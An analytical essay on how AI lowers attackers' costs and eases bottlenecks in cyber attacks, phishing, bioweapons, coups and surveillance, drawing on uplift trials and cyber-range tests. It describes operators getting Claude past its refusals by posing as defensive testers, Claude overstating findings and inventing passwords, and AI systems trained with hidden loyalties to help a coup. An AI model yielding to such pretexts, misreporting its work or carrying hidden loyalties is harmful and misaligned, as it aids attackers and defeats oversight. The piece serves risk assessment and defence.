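Skilled people could find software flaws long before AI models could, so a developer accused of helping attackers can often reply that "it could already be done". The same could be said of the atomic bomb, since air forces had destroyed many cities before August 1945. In 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Destruction at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* estimated what it would have taken to cause the same damage and casualties with conventional bombs. At Hiroshima, where one plane dropped one atomic bomb, it would have taken 220 B-29 bombers carrying 1,200 tons of incendiary bombs, 400 tons of high explosive and 500 tons of fragmentation bombs. Nagasaki would have taken 125 bombers and 1,200 tons of bombs. These figures assume conditions like those on the days of the atomic attacks.

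The United States could send out 220 bombers in a night, so it could have caused the same destruction without the atomic bomb, but only by using far more aircraft, fuel and crews. With enough atomic bombs, the same fleet could have attacked 220 cities. In 1945 the country had only a few, so needing fewer aircraft for each city did little to increase the number of cities it could destroy. This saving mattered much more once factories were producing the bombs in large numbers.

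The first atomic attacks were expensive if the total includes the Manhattan Project, which developed the bomb, but the government paid for that research only once. Each later attack needed only another bomb and another plane. AI models also cost a great deal to develop and little to use. Because the developer pays for the training, an attacker pays only for the use.

### The attacker's rule

Someone who attacks for money, and who is indifferent to risk, will make an attempt if

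p × G > c

where p is the chance of success, G the gain from a success and c the cost of the attempt. Dividing both sides by p gives the smallest gain that makes an attempt worthwhile, c/p. If the chance of success is 1% and an attempt costs $100, the target has to be worth more than $10,000. If the cost falls to $1, any target worth more than $100 will do. The attack is no better than before and still fails 99 times out of 100, but everyone with between $100 and $10,000 to lose has become a target.

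The cost has to include everything the attacker gives up or risks, such as time and imprisonment. Suppose these other costs come to $50 per attempt. Cutting the price of the tool from $100 to $1 then lowers the total cost from $150 to $51, and the smallest worthwhile gain from $15,000 to $5,100. A 99% cut in the tool's price therefore lowers that minimum gain by only about two thirds.

The rule also assumes that attackers can afford every attempt worth making, but many can't. Someone with $1,000 can make ten attempts at $100 each, with about a 10% chance that at least one succeeds. At $1 each, the same money buys 1,000 attempts, and at least one will almost certainly succeed if the attempts are independent. Often they aren't, because a filter that stops one fraudulent email may also stop the other 999.

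### How many new targets a lower cost opens

The number of new targets depends on how many people or organisations are worth more than the new threshold but less than the old one. Suppose a rich country and a poor country each have 1,000 firms and 100,000 households. A successful fraud would take $20,000 from each firm in either country, $500 from each household in the rich country and $50 from each household in the poor one. Attackers try every worthwhile target once a year and succeed 1% of the time.

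At $100 an attempt, only the firms are worth attacking, and expected losses are $200,000 a year in each country. At $1 an attempt, the rich country's households become worth attacking too. They lose $500,000 a year, bringing the country's total to $700,000. The poor country's losses stay at $200,000 because $50 is still below the $100 threshold.

A calculation like Fogel's social saving, which keeps the amount of work fixed, would show attackers in both countries saving $99 on each of 1,000 attempts. It would leave out the half a million dollars that the new victims lose.

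### When cheapness changes little

A lower cost has little effect if cost was not what held attackers back. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December report led by the risk-management organisation SaferAI. They estimate what criminals achieve without AI when they attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In their estimate, a group of about ten people makes 200 attempts a year, and 6.4% succeed. The average ransom is $165,000 per victim, including the 70% who pay nothing.

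On these figures, an attempt brings in $10,560 on average, so it is profitable at any cost below that. If AI cut the cost from $2,000 to $200, the group would keep more of the money, but under the rule it would still make the same attacks. It might need more servers or more people to make additional ones. Higher profits could still attract new groups over time, and the harm would then grow faster than the groups' income, because each successful attack also costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and lost business.

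Sometimes the scarce resource is needed later in the crime. A fraudster, for example, needs bank accounts to receive stolen money. If the available accounts can handle the takings from only ten victims a week, emails that catch 100 victims a week are no more useful than emails that catch ten.

The number of people who want to do harm also limits how much harm a cheaper method can add. Cheap fraud can attract almost anyone who wants money, but very few people want to poison strangers, however cheap it is. Suppose ten people in a country want to. If nine of them can already afford the means, a cheaper method adds at most one attacker. If only one can, it adds up to nine, which may be a serious increase when each attack could kill many people. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers AI unlikely to change cyber attackers' basic goals, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale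 and efficiency (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

Murray and colleagues distinguish three ways in which AI can help an attacker:

- Efficacy uplift is the probability that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the probability without it.
- Volume uplift is the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without it, where the number of attacks is the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes.
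- Target uplift is the extent to which attackers who used to pick smaller victims can take on larger, richer and perhaps better-defended ones. It has no simple formula.

Suppose ten attackers each make 200 attempts a year and succeed 5% of the time. With AI, there are 15 attackers, who each make 300 attempts a year and succeed 6% of the time. Efficacy uplift is 1.2 and volume uplift is 2.25. Their product is 2.7, so successful attacks rise from 100 to 270 a year.

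A lower cost per attempt mostly produces volume uplift. Attacks on people who were previously too poor to be worth attacking also count as volume uplift, because target uplift covers only moves towards larger victims.

The report applies these measures to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. With the best AI of October 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine, and no single kind of uplift drove the results. Efficacy rose in seven scenarios. Volume generally rose too, most in phishing and data breaches. The evidence for target uplift was unclear. In the ransomware scenarios, more groups attacked small firms, but the number attacking large firms barely rose. In the infrastructure scenarios, AI drew relatively more attackers to large sites, but successful attacks grew more slowly there than at small sites.

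Murray and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the change in harm among the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. The most important factor varied between scenarios but was never the number of attempts per attacker. They attributed this partly to the greater risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure, which cheap AI does not remove.

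This is weak evidence against the idea that AI matters mainly because it makes attempts cheap. In eight of the nine scenarios, the estimates came from an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing the parts of five cybersecurity experts. Nine human experts also gave estimates for ransomware against smaller firms. The model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If the same bias affects the other scenarios, the report understates volume uplift much more than efficacy uplift. The report also leaves out how defenders would react, and it advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

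### Phishing experiments

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared phishing emails written cheaply by AI with more expensive ones written by human experts. It measured the share of recipients who clicked on a link. The click rate was 12% for ordinary scam emails from online databases, 54% for emails by human experts and for emails by AI alone, and 56% for emails by AI with some human help. Several studies a year earlier had found that AI needed human help to match the experts.

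A comparison with human experts alone would show that AI doesn't make phishing emails more effective. But experts' time is expensive, so criminals could afford expert-written emails only for valuable targets. According to an estimate in the experiment's economic analysis, AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable.

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) explains why language models could lead to more phishing attacks. Mass phishing is still the cheapest method per email, but a tailored email written with a language model costs only slightly more. Attackers may therefore switch to tailored emails, and the higher profit gives them more reason to attack.

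The table shows how this could work. Its click rates come from the 2024 experiment. The costs are assumed, as is the rate of one $1,000 theft per 100 clicks.

| Method | Click rate | Expected gain per email | Assumed cost | Profit per email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass scam email | 12% | $1.20 | $0.01 | $1.19 |
| Tailored, by an expert | 54% | $5.40 | $20.00 | −$14.60 |
| Tailored, by AI | 54% | $5.40 | $0.20 | $5.20 |

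Without AI, a criminal could have an expert write this target a tailored email, but it would lose money, so the criminal sends a mass email instead. AI makes the tailored email the best choice, and both the criminal's profit and the target's expected loss rise more than fourfold. The smallest theft that justifies a tailored email falls from about $3,700 to $37.

The 54% click rate doesn't predict how many people criminals will defraud, because a click is only one step in a fraud and the email has to get past spam filters first. But the experiment is two years old, and newer models are unlikely to write worse emails.

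A more recent study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), provides less evidence about behaviour because it asked people to rate emails, which is different from acting on them. One group judged emails written by a language model, and another, with about the same knowledge of phishing, judged phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The AI's emails averaged 4.17 for realism, compared with 3.77 for the others, and the more personal an AI email seemed, the less suspicious people found it. These ratings support the view that tailoring works.

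### A hardened network for $168

Breaking into a well-defended company takes much more skill than writing an email. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network so far, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had no deliberately planted way in, unlike the small, weakly defended network in the institute's earlier test.

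Each model started with a connection to the network but no password. Its task was to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division, and it had to work out how to do this on its own.

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
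| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The successful models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. They could do something GPT-5.6 Sol could not, but their only advantage over a team of expert hackers may have been lower cost.

Several test conditions helped the models, most of them listed in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One of Windows' own defences was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

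Other conditions may have worked against the models. They had no human to steer them, and the institute thinks larger budgets or better supporting software could improve the results. The simulated network was also unusual because it was small and used no cloud services. Real networks have more old equipment and more users who make mistakes, but many also have security staff.

By the attacker's rule, an attack that costs $168 is worthwhile for any gain above $168 if every run succeeds, as in the test. If active defenders and the correct router settings reduced the chance of success to 1%, the gain would have to exceed $16,800, which is still only about a tenth of the average ransom in the ransomware example. An attacker would also have to get past the model's safeguards or find an equally capable model without them, and then turn access to the network into money.

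The $168 is the price with AI, so to work out how much cheaper the attack has become, we would also need to know what a human team would charge for the same job from the same starting position. If a human team charged $50,000, the threshold at a 1% chance of success would fall from $5 million to $16,800, and many more companies would become worth attacking. The institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is a different use from having them work alone.

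### AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

Criminals are already using cheaper and simpler systems. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used cheap open models, or illegally resold access to closed ones, with software that lets AI agents operate hacking tools. Much of this software was originally meant for security testers. The agency found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited and said the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked, but it still called the result "an uplift in capability".

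A person could always have searched a company's systems for a forgotten key or an unprotected connection, but a thorough search took too long to be worthwhile against most companies. An AI agent can find such a mistake in minutes and keep searching however repetitive the work is. For now, this kind of attack is easy to detect, so it is most dangerous to organisations that aren't watching their networks. The NCSC believes that ordinary good security would prevent nearly all of the attacks it has seen.

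It is harder to tell whether the total number of attacks has risen. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that AI was uncovering software flaws at a surging rate, but that experts had not yet seen a matching increase in their exploitation. Some attackers may have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway. If a country goes from 100 attacks a month to 120, and 60 of the 120 use AI, a reasonable first estimate is that AI has added 20 attacks rather than 60. The added harm would be greater than this suggests if attacks would otherwise have declined, or if the other 40 AI attacks do more damage than they would have done without AI.

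## Human bottlenecks: skill, labour and the consent of others

An AI agent that spends hours searching a company's network does work that a person would otherwise have to do. Shortages of people have held back many harmful plans. A group may lack the right skill, have too few people for the work, or need help from people who refuse. The shortage that matters most is the one at the bottleneck, the step or resource that most limits whether the plan succeeds.

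### A chain of steps

Many undertakings work only if every step works. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a group must complete five steps, with a 90% chance of success at each of four and a 1% chance at the fifth. Its overall chance of success is 0.66%. An AI model that raises the weak step to 90% raises the overall chance to 59%, ninety times as high. A model that makes one of the strong steps certain raises the overall chance only to 0.73%, about a ninth higher. A model could therefore score 100% on a test of a strong step and hardly change the danger.

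Help with one step can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1/p, where p is the chance of succeeding at that step without help. If people already succeed at a step half the time, help with that step can at most double the overall chance. An analyst who knows roughly how hard each step is can estimate this limit before anyone tests the tool. But many models help a little with every step, and small improvements multiply. Raising the chance of success at each of five steps from 50% to 60% makes overall success about 2.5 times as likely.

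People can also retry a step that fails. With 100 independent attempts at the 1% step, at least one will work 63% of the time. A hard step is a bottleneck only if failures are slow, expensive or likely to get the group caught. Real steps are also less independent than in the formula, since someone who is good at one is often good at the others. Sometimes people also find a way around a step.

### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

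*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) used a chain like this to ask who is most likely to cause a biological attack. It assumed that actors become much rarer as their power increases, and that an actor's chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. The model implies that the perpetrator of an attack would probably be powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. With fewer steps, weak actors quickly become the more likely source. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on an actor's chance of success.

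To see why, consider a simpler version in which 1,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, and one powerful actor has a 90% chance.

| Steps | Expected successes, 1,000 weak actors | Expected successes, one powerful actor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The powerful actor accounts for 98% of the expected successes when there are five steps, but only about 7% when there are two. A tool that removes steps can therefore change which attackers account for most of the successes, as well as how many succeed.

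The example unrealistically assumes that everybody tries. A government that fears retaliation may never try, as with gas in the Second World War. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that amateurs should get most of the attention. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, who think AI companies' focus on a lone "virus terrorist" has left states and terrorist groups under-examined. Whether they are right depends partly on how many steps AI removes for amateurs, which depends on how much of the necessary skill it can supply.

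### Copying the atomic bomb

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people usually learn by doing. It is harder to pass on than some other skills because it is hard to write down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Their everyday example is riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions.

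MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that tacit knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons. If every designer died without training a successor, they argued, a later generation would have to do something closer to reinventing the bomb than copying it. Their best evidence is how long copying took. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave them top priority. MacKenzie and Spinardi note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the Soviet physicists still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American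 bomb.

Missing know-how explains only part of these delays, because both countries also had to produce plutonium, which took an enormous effort in the war-damaged Soviet Union. Plutonium production was not an obstacle for the second American weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952 at Livermore, California. Its designers had all the written knowledge of the first laboratory, Los Alamos, and their first two tests still failed, according to Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. But they were trying new designs, so the failures don't prove that they couldn't have copied an old one.

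Livermore later tested what people could do with written knowledge alone. In the secret "Nth Country Experiment", which Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts, it asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, and they succeeded on paper. The experiment shows that the design step was easier than its secrecy suggested, but it doesn't show how they would have managed the remaining steps, because nobody asked them to build the weapon.

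Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme. It makes early failures more common and the effort slower and more expensive, which gives other countries time to notice and respond. He adds that the need for tacit knowledge changes over time. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines that laboratories can buy. MacKenzie and Spinardi caution that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude nuclear device fairly quickly.

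### State bioweapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, argues that know-how matters even more in biology, because living organisms are unpredictable and materials are comparatively easy to get. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet facility that opened in the 1970s with leading virologists. The virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from specialists at another facility. Veterans of the American programme, which started without such specialists, told her it took about two decades to reach the same point. She also says expertise with one organism helps little with another, so a group that fails and switches organisms has to start again.

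Publications leave out much of this knowledge. Philip Egert notes that one controversial influenza experiment took ten years of preparation and four of research, but the published article was eight pages long (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book).

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* that even a programme with the right information and experts may fail, because success also depends on intangible factors such as management. Rigid planning and secrecy led some Soviet staff to fake results, and poor coordination held back the American programme. But Lynn Eden points out in the same set of reviews that the inefficient Soviet programme still produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, so bad management is a much weaker barrier for a state with enough resources to tolerate waste.

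Ben Ouagrham-Gormley once asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage, and at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know. By the end he had changed his mind, and American veterans did the same. This illustrates the chain formula, in which a plan can be unlikely even though each step is plausible. But the exercise may exaggerate the difficulty, because veterans tend to describe what their own programmes did, and a terrorist group might accept something much cruder.

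George Mason University (2024) summarised her view that AI doesn't overcome this barrier because new tools require new expertise. That argument is weaker now for software, though not necessarily for laboratory work. The coding agents in the ReproBAIT experiment rebuilt a function of a private biological tool without expert guidance, so AI can supply some of the expertise that AI tools require.

### Aum Shinrikyo

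The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed in its attempt to make biological weapons despite having money, dedicated staff and strong motivation. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive known outside a government. The cult opened its first weapons laboratory in 1990. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* describes how members sprayed botulinum toxin from trucks near the Imperial Palace, the parliament and American bases. The toxin was harmless because their methods were crude, and nobody noticed the attacks. They then turned to anthrax, which they released over a neighbourhood in 1993. Some pets and birds died and residents complained of the smell, but no people were injured.

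The cult did better with chemical weapons, including the nerve agent it used on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011) investigated why in *Aum Shinrikyo*, partly by interviewing leading members, some of them on death row. At the study's launch, Richard Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Egert adds that the cult lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

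Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, infers that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be far harder than many people have claimed. The case is good evidence that money and determination are not enough. It is weaker evidence of which step was the bottleneck, because the cult failed at several and any one of those failures might have been enough on its own. It also covers only one group, working with the tools and information of the early 1990s. Bleek found that repeated failures did not deter the cult, so it would probably have continued long enough to benefit from better help. The subway attack also shows that people who get stuck on one kind of weapon may switch to another.

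### SecureBio's case against relying on inexperience

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio thinks that many people take too much comfort from such history. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate how long each takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
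| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but claim that the simplest route to biological harm doesn't need it. They argue that basic laboratory skills are common because training material is easy to find, a few weeks of practice is often enough and many procedures tolerate mistakes. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students enter an international competition in biological engineering each year.

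Both sides therefore agree that some skills take years to learn. They disagree about whether a dangerous outcome depends on those skills, and the history of state programmes can't settle this, because governments wanted reliable weapons and a terrorist may not. The student numbers are also weaker evidence than they look, because most students learn with a teacher at hand, in a working laboratory, using tested procedures. A person working alone and in secret has to find and correct mistakes without that help.

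If basic skill is as common as Jia and colleagues say, inexperience can't explain why biological attacks have been so rare. Hundreds of thousands of people already have the skill, and almost none of them want to cause a catastrophe. As with cheaper methods, a chatbot that taught the basics would add risk only through the few people who want to do harm and still lack the means. A chatbot that also helped with the skills at the bottom of the table would be more dangerous, because even most graduates lack them. Laboratory trials can measure how much models help novices at the bench.

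### Labour: an espionage campaign in 2025

Labour can be scarce even when skill is not, because an expert can only do so much in a day. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its model Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude mapped networks, found and exploited flaws, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by intelligence value.

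People still chose the targets and built the software that divided each attack into small tasks and passed these to copies of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators posed as employees of security firms carrying out defensive tests. They approved the move from searching a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. They also had to check the results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. After the break-ins, other teams seem to have taken over the access.

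In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while an operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. At ten minutes for every four hours, one person could oversee 24 jobs at once. Anthropic estimates that people did 10% to 20% of the work overall. If people would otherwise have done all the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. To run more than that, they would have to hand over some of the remaining work too.

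Only a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded, so plentiful labour didn't make most targets easy to breach. The group mostly used freely available hacking tools. Anthropic can't observe what the group would have done without Claude, and a well-funded state group might have hired more hackers or attacked fewer, more carefully chosen organisations. The added risk may be larger from groups that can't hire, and Anthropic warns that less experienced attackers could now attempt campaigns on this scale. But they would first need software to run the attacks, which this group had the skill to build.

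Having to check the AI's work slowed attackers in 2025, and Anthropic called its false results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors are probably a smaller obstacle now. In the Zero Energy test a year later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time without anyone checking its work. Attackers are still needed mostly to choose targets and use what they steal.

### Consent: coups and surveillance

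Hired hackers can also refuse an order or tell someone about it. This matters most for plans that need many people. In March 1920 troops seized Berlin for Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, but civil servants refused his orders, workers went on strike, and his government collapsed within days. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners had tanks in Moscow, but members of elite units would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed after three days.

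Suppose each participant in a plot independently has a 2% chance of refusing or reporting it, and one such person is enough to end it. The chance that nobody refuses or reports it is then 0.98ⁿ for n participants, or 82% for ten people, 13% for a hundred and less than 0.01% for five hundred. In practice, participants watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. Soldiers who expect a coup to succeed may go along with it even if they dislike it, and many coups have needed little more from them. Refusal is most likely to stop a plot when most people expect others to refuse.

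Mass surveillance has also needed many willing people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informants in a country of some 16 million. A government that wanted to read ten minutes' worth of messages a day from each of 10 million people would need about 208,000 full-time readers, any of whom might leak what they saw. If a language model could do the reading for one cent per person per day, the government would pay $100,000 a day and need only a small staff.

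Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks AI could remove this check on power altogether. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that leaders have always depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse, and that sufficiently capable AI systems could replace them. The paper describes three ways this might happen. A head of government could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone inside an AI company could train hidden loyalties into systems that governments and armies later adopt. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover or develop weapons. Davidson also discusses the subject in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

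### Objections to the argument about coups

AI systems might refuse too. Developers can train them not to help with a coup, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules to that effect, along with audits for hidden loyalties. But the espionage campaign shows that outsiders can get round a refusal by lying, and people who control the training could remove it, whereas nobody has that kind of control over a soldier's conscience. Soldiers also decide separately, while a million copies of one model would probably all respond alike, so one successful deception could be enough.

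Another objection is that consent would still be necessary, only earlier. An army has to buy the AI systems, lawmakers have to fund them and engineers have to install them, and any of these people could insist on safeguards. This is a good reason to expect a slower and more visible process than the word "coup" suggests. But early consent offers less protection against hidden loyalties, because people can't object to what they don't know about. Moving consent earlier also replaces a check that operates during a coup, when the stakes are obvious, with one that depends on procurement decisions made years before.

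The plotters' rivals may also have AI. If courts, legislatures and opposing parts of the armed forces have equally good systems, they may detect a plot sooner. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar agree that this matters and propose that several institutions share access to the most capable systems.

Plotters would also have to trust their AI. A commenter on the paper argues that anyone who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned system, one with aims of its own, to take power, because few people would be left to control it. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but it is also a further danger to everyone else.

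No AI-enabled coup has happened, so the case for added risk rests on reasoning about how machines could replace the people a coup depends on. The added risk varies by country. Where a ruler already has a loyal army and an obedient civil service, replacing them with machines changes little. The difference would be largest in an established democracy, where a coup is hard mainly because thousands of people would probably refuse to take part. AI surveillance is a nearer prospect, since language models already read and sort text well and at low cost.

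### The next bottleneck

To judge what AI adds to a plan, an analyst should find the main bottleneck, ask whether AI eases it, and then ask what the next bottleneck would be, which is easy to neglect. Suppose a plan needs five steps to succeed, three with a 90% chance of success, one with 5% and one with 1%. Its overall chance is 0.036%. A tool that raises the 5% step to 90% increases the overall chance to 0.66%, a gain of about 0.6 percentage points. Now suppose another model has already raised the 1% step to 90%. The overall chance starts at 3.3%, and the same tool raises it to 59%, a gain of 56 points.

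The tool multiplies the chance of success by 18 in both cases, but its marginal risk is about ninety times as large once the other bottleneck is gone. A finding that a model adds little risk can therefore become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Analysts can prepare for this by recording whether people finished and, if not, which step stopped them, and by reassessing the risk when a new tool, a price cut or a change in the law makes that step easier.

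## Measuring uplift in controlled trials

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give everyone the same task and compare the results. The group without AI provides the comparison missing from the case of the physician in Gujarat, which nobody can rerun without a chatbot.

The group without AI is the counterfactual. Participants are assigned at random because people who choose to use AI may also be more capable or determined than people who don't, and a simple comparison would mix the effects of those differences with the effect of the AI. With random assignment, the groups differ on average only in their access to AI, and statistical methods can estimate how easily chance could have produced the gap in their results. The trial shows how a group would have done without AI, but it can't show this for any one member.

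The control group normally has internet access, because an attacker without AI would still have search engines, journals and instructional videos. Comparing AI with no help at all would overstate what AI adds. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a harmless stand-in task that needs similar skills. Graders don't know which group produced the work, so their expectations can't affect the scores. Researchers also usually register their main measure in advance, which stops them from picking the most striking result afterwards.

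In 2024, OpenAI and the think tank RAND each published a well-known early trial. Participants answered questions or wrote plans about biological threats, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Neither trial found a statistically significant difference between the groups, meaning one that chance would rarely produce. Both used models from 2023 and neither involved laboratory work, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

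### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, which ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. About four fifths were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

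Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models, so that the course could not explain any difference between the groups. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. The AI group could use ordinary websites and the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with the usual safety filters switched off. For the other group, the organisers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines.

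Nobody taught the participants any methods. They received a goal for each of five tasks, a fully equipped laboratory and a stock list that included things they didn't need. Three core tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants handed in samples under code names, and two couriers who took no part in grading mixed the samples from both groups before passing them on. The participants, however, knew whether they had AI.

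Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The first row was the main measure, and only four people in the AI group and five in the other completed the core tasks. If two more people with AI had finished, their group's rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's. The trial therefore found no significant difference in completion.

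The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI and 63% of those without it succeeded at this task. That difference was significant, but excluding dropouts partly undoes the random assignment.

Completion rates also don't measure partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the control group succeeded. They estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Partial progress matters because an attacker has no eight-week deadline. With more time, the AI group might have turned its lead at the early steps into more completed tasks, or both groups might have got stuck at the same steps.

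The participants did not use the models fully. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photo, although photos can help a model diagnose a problem. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

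### What the interval rules out

Because so few people finished, the main comparison was very imprecise. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies in that range.

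Suppose 10% of novices can do a certain task with the internet alone. The best estimate is that about 14% could do it with AI, with an interval from about 7% to 26%. This is strong evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models made novices five or ten times as likely to succeed at such tasks. It doesn't rule out that AI doubled their chance of success, made no difference, or made them somewhat less likely to succeed, though the estimated probability that AI helped was 85.5%.

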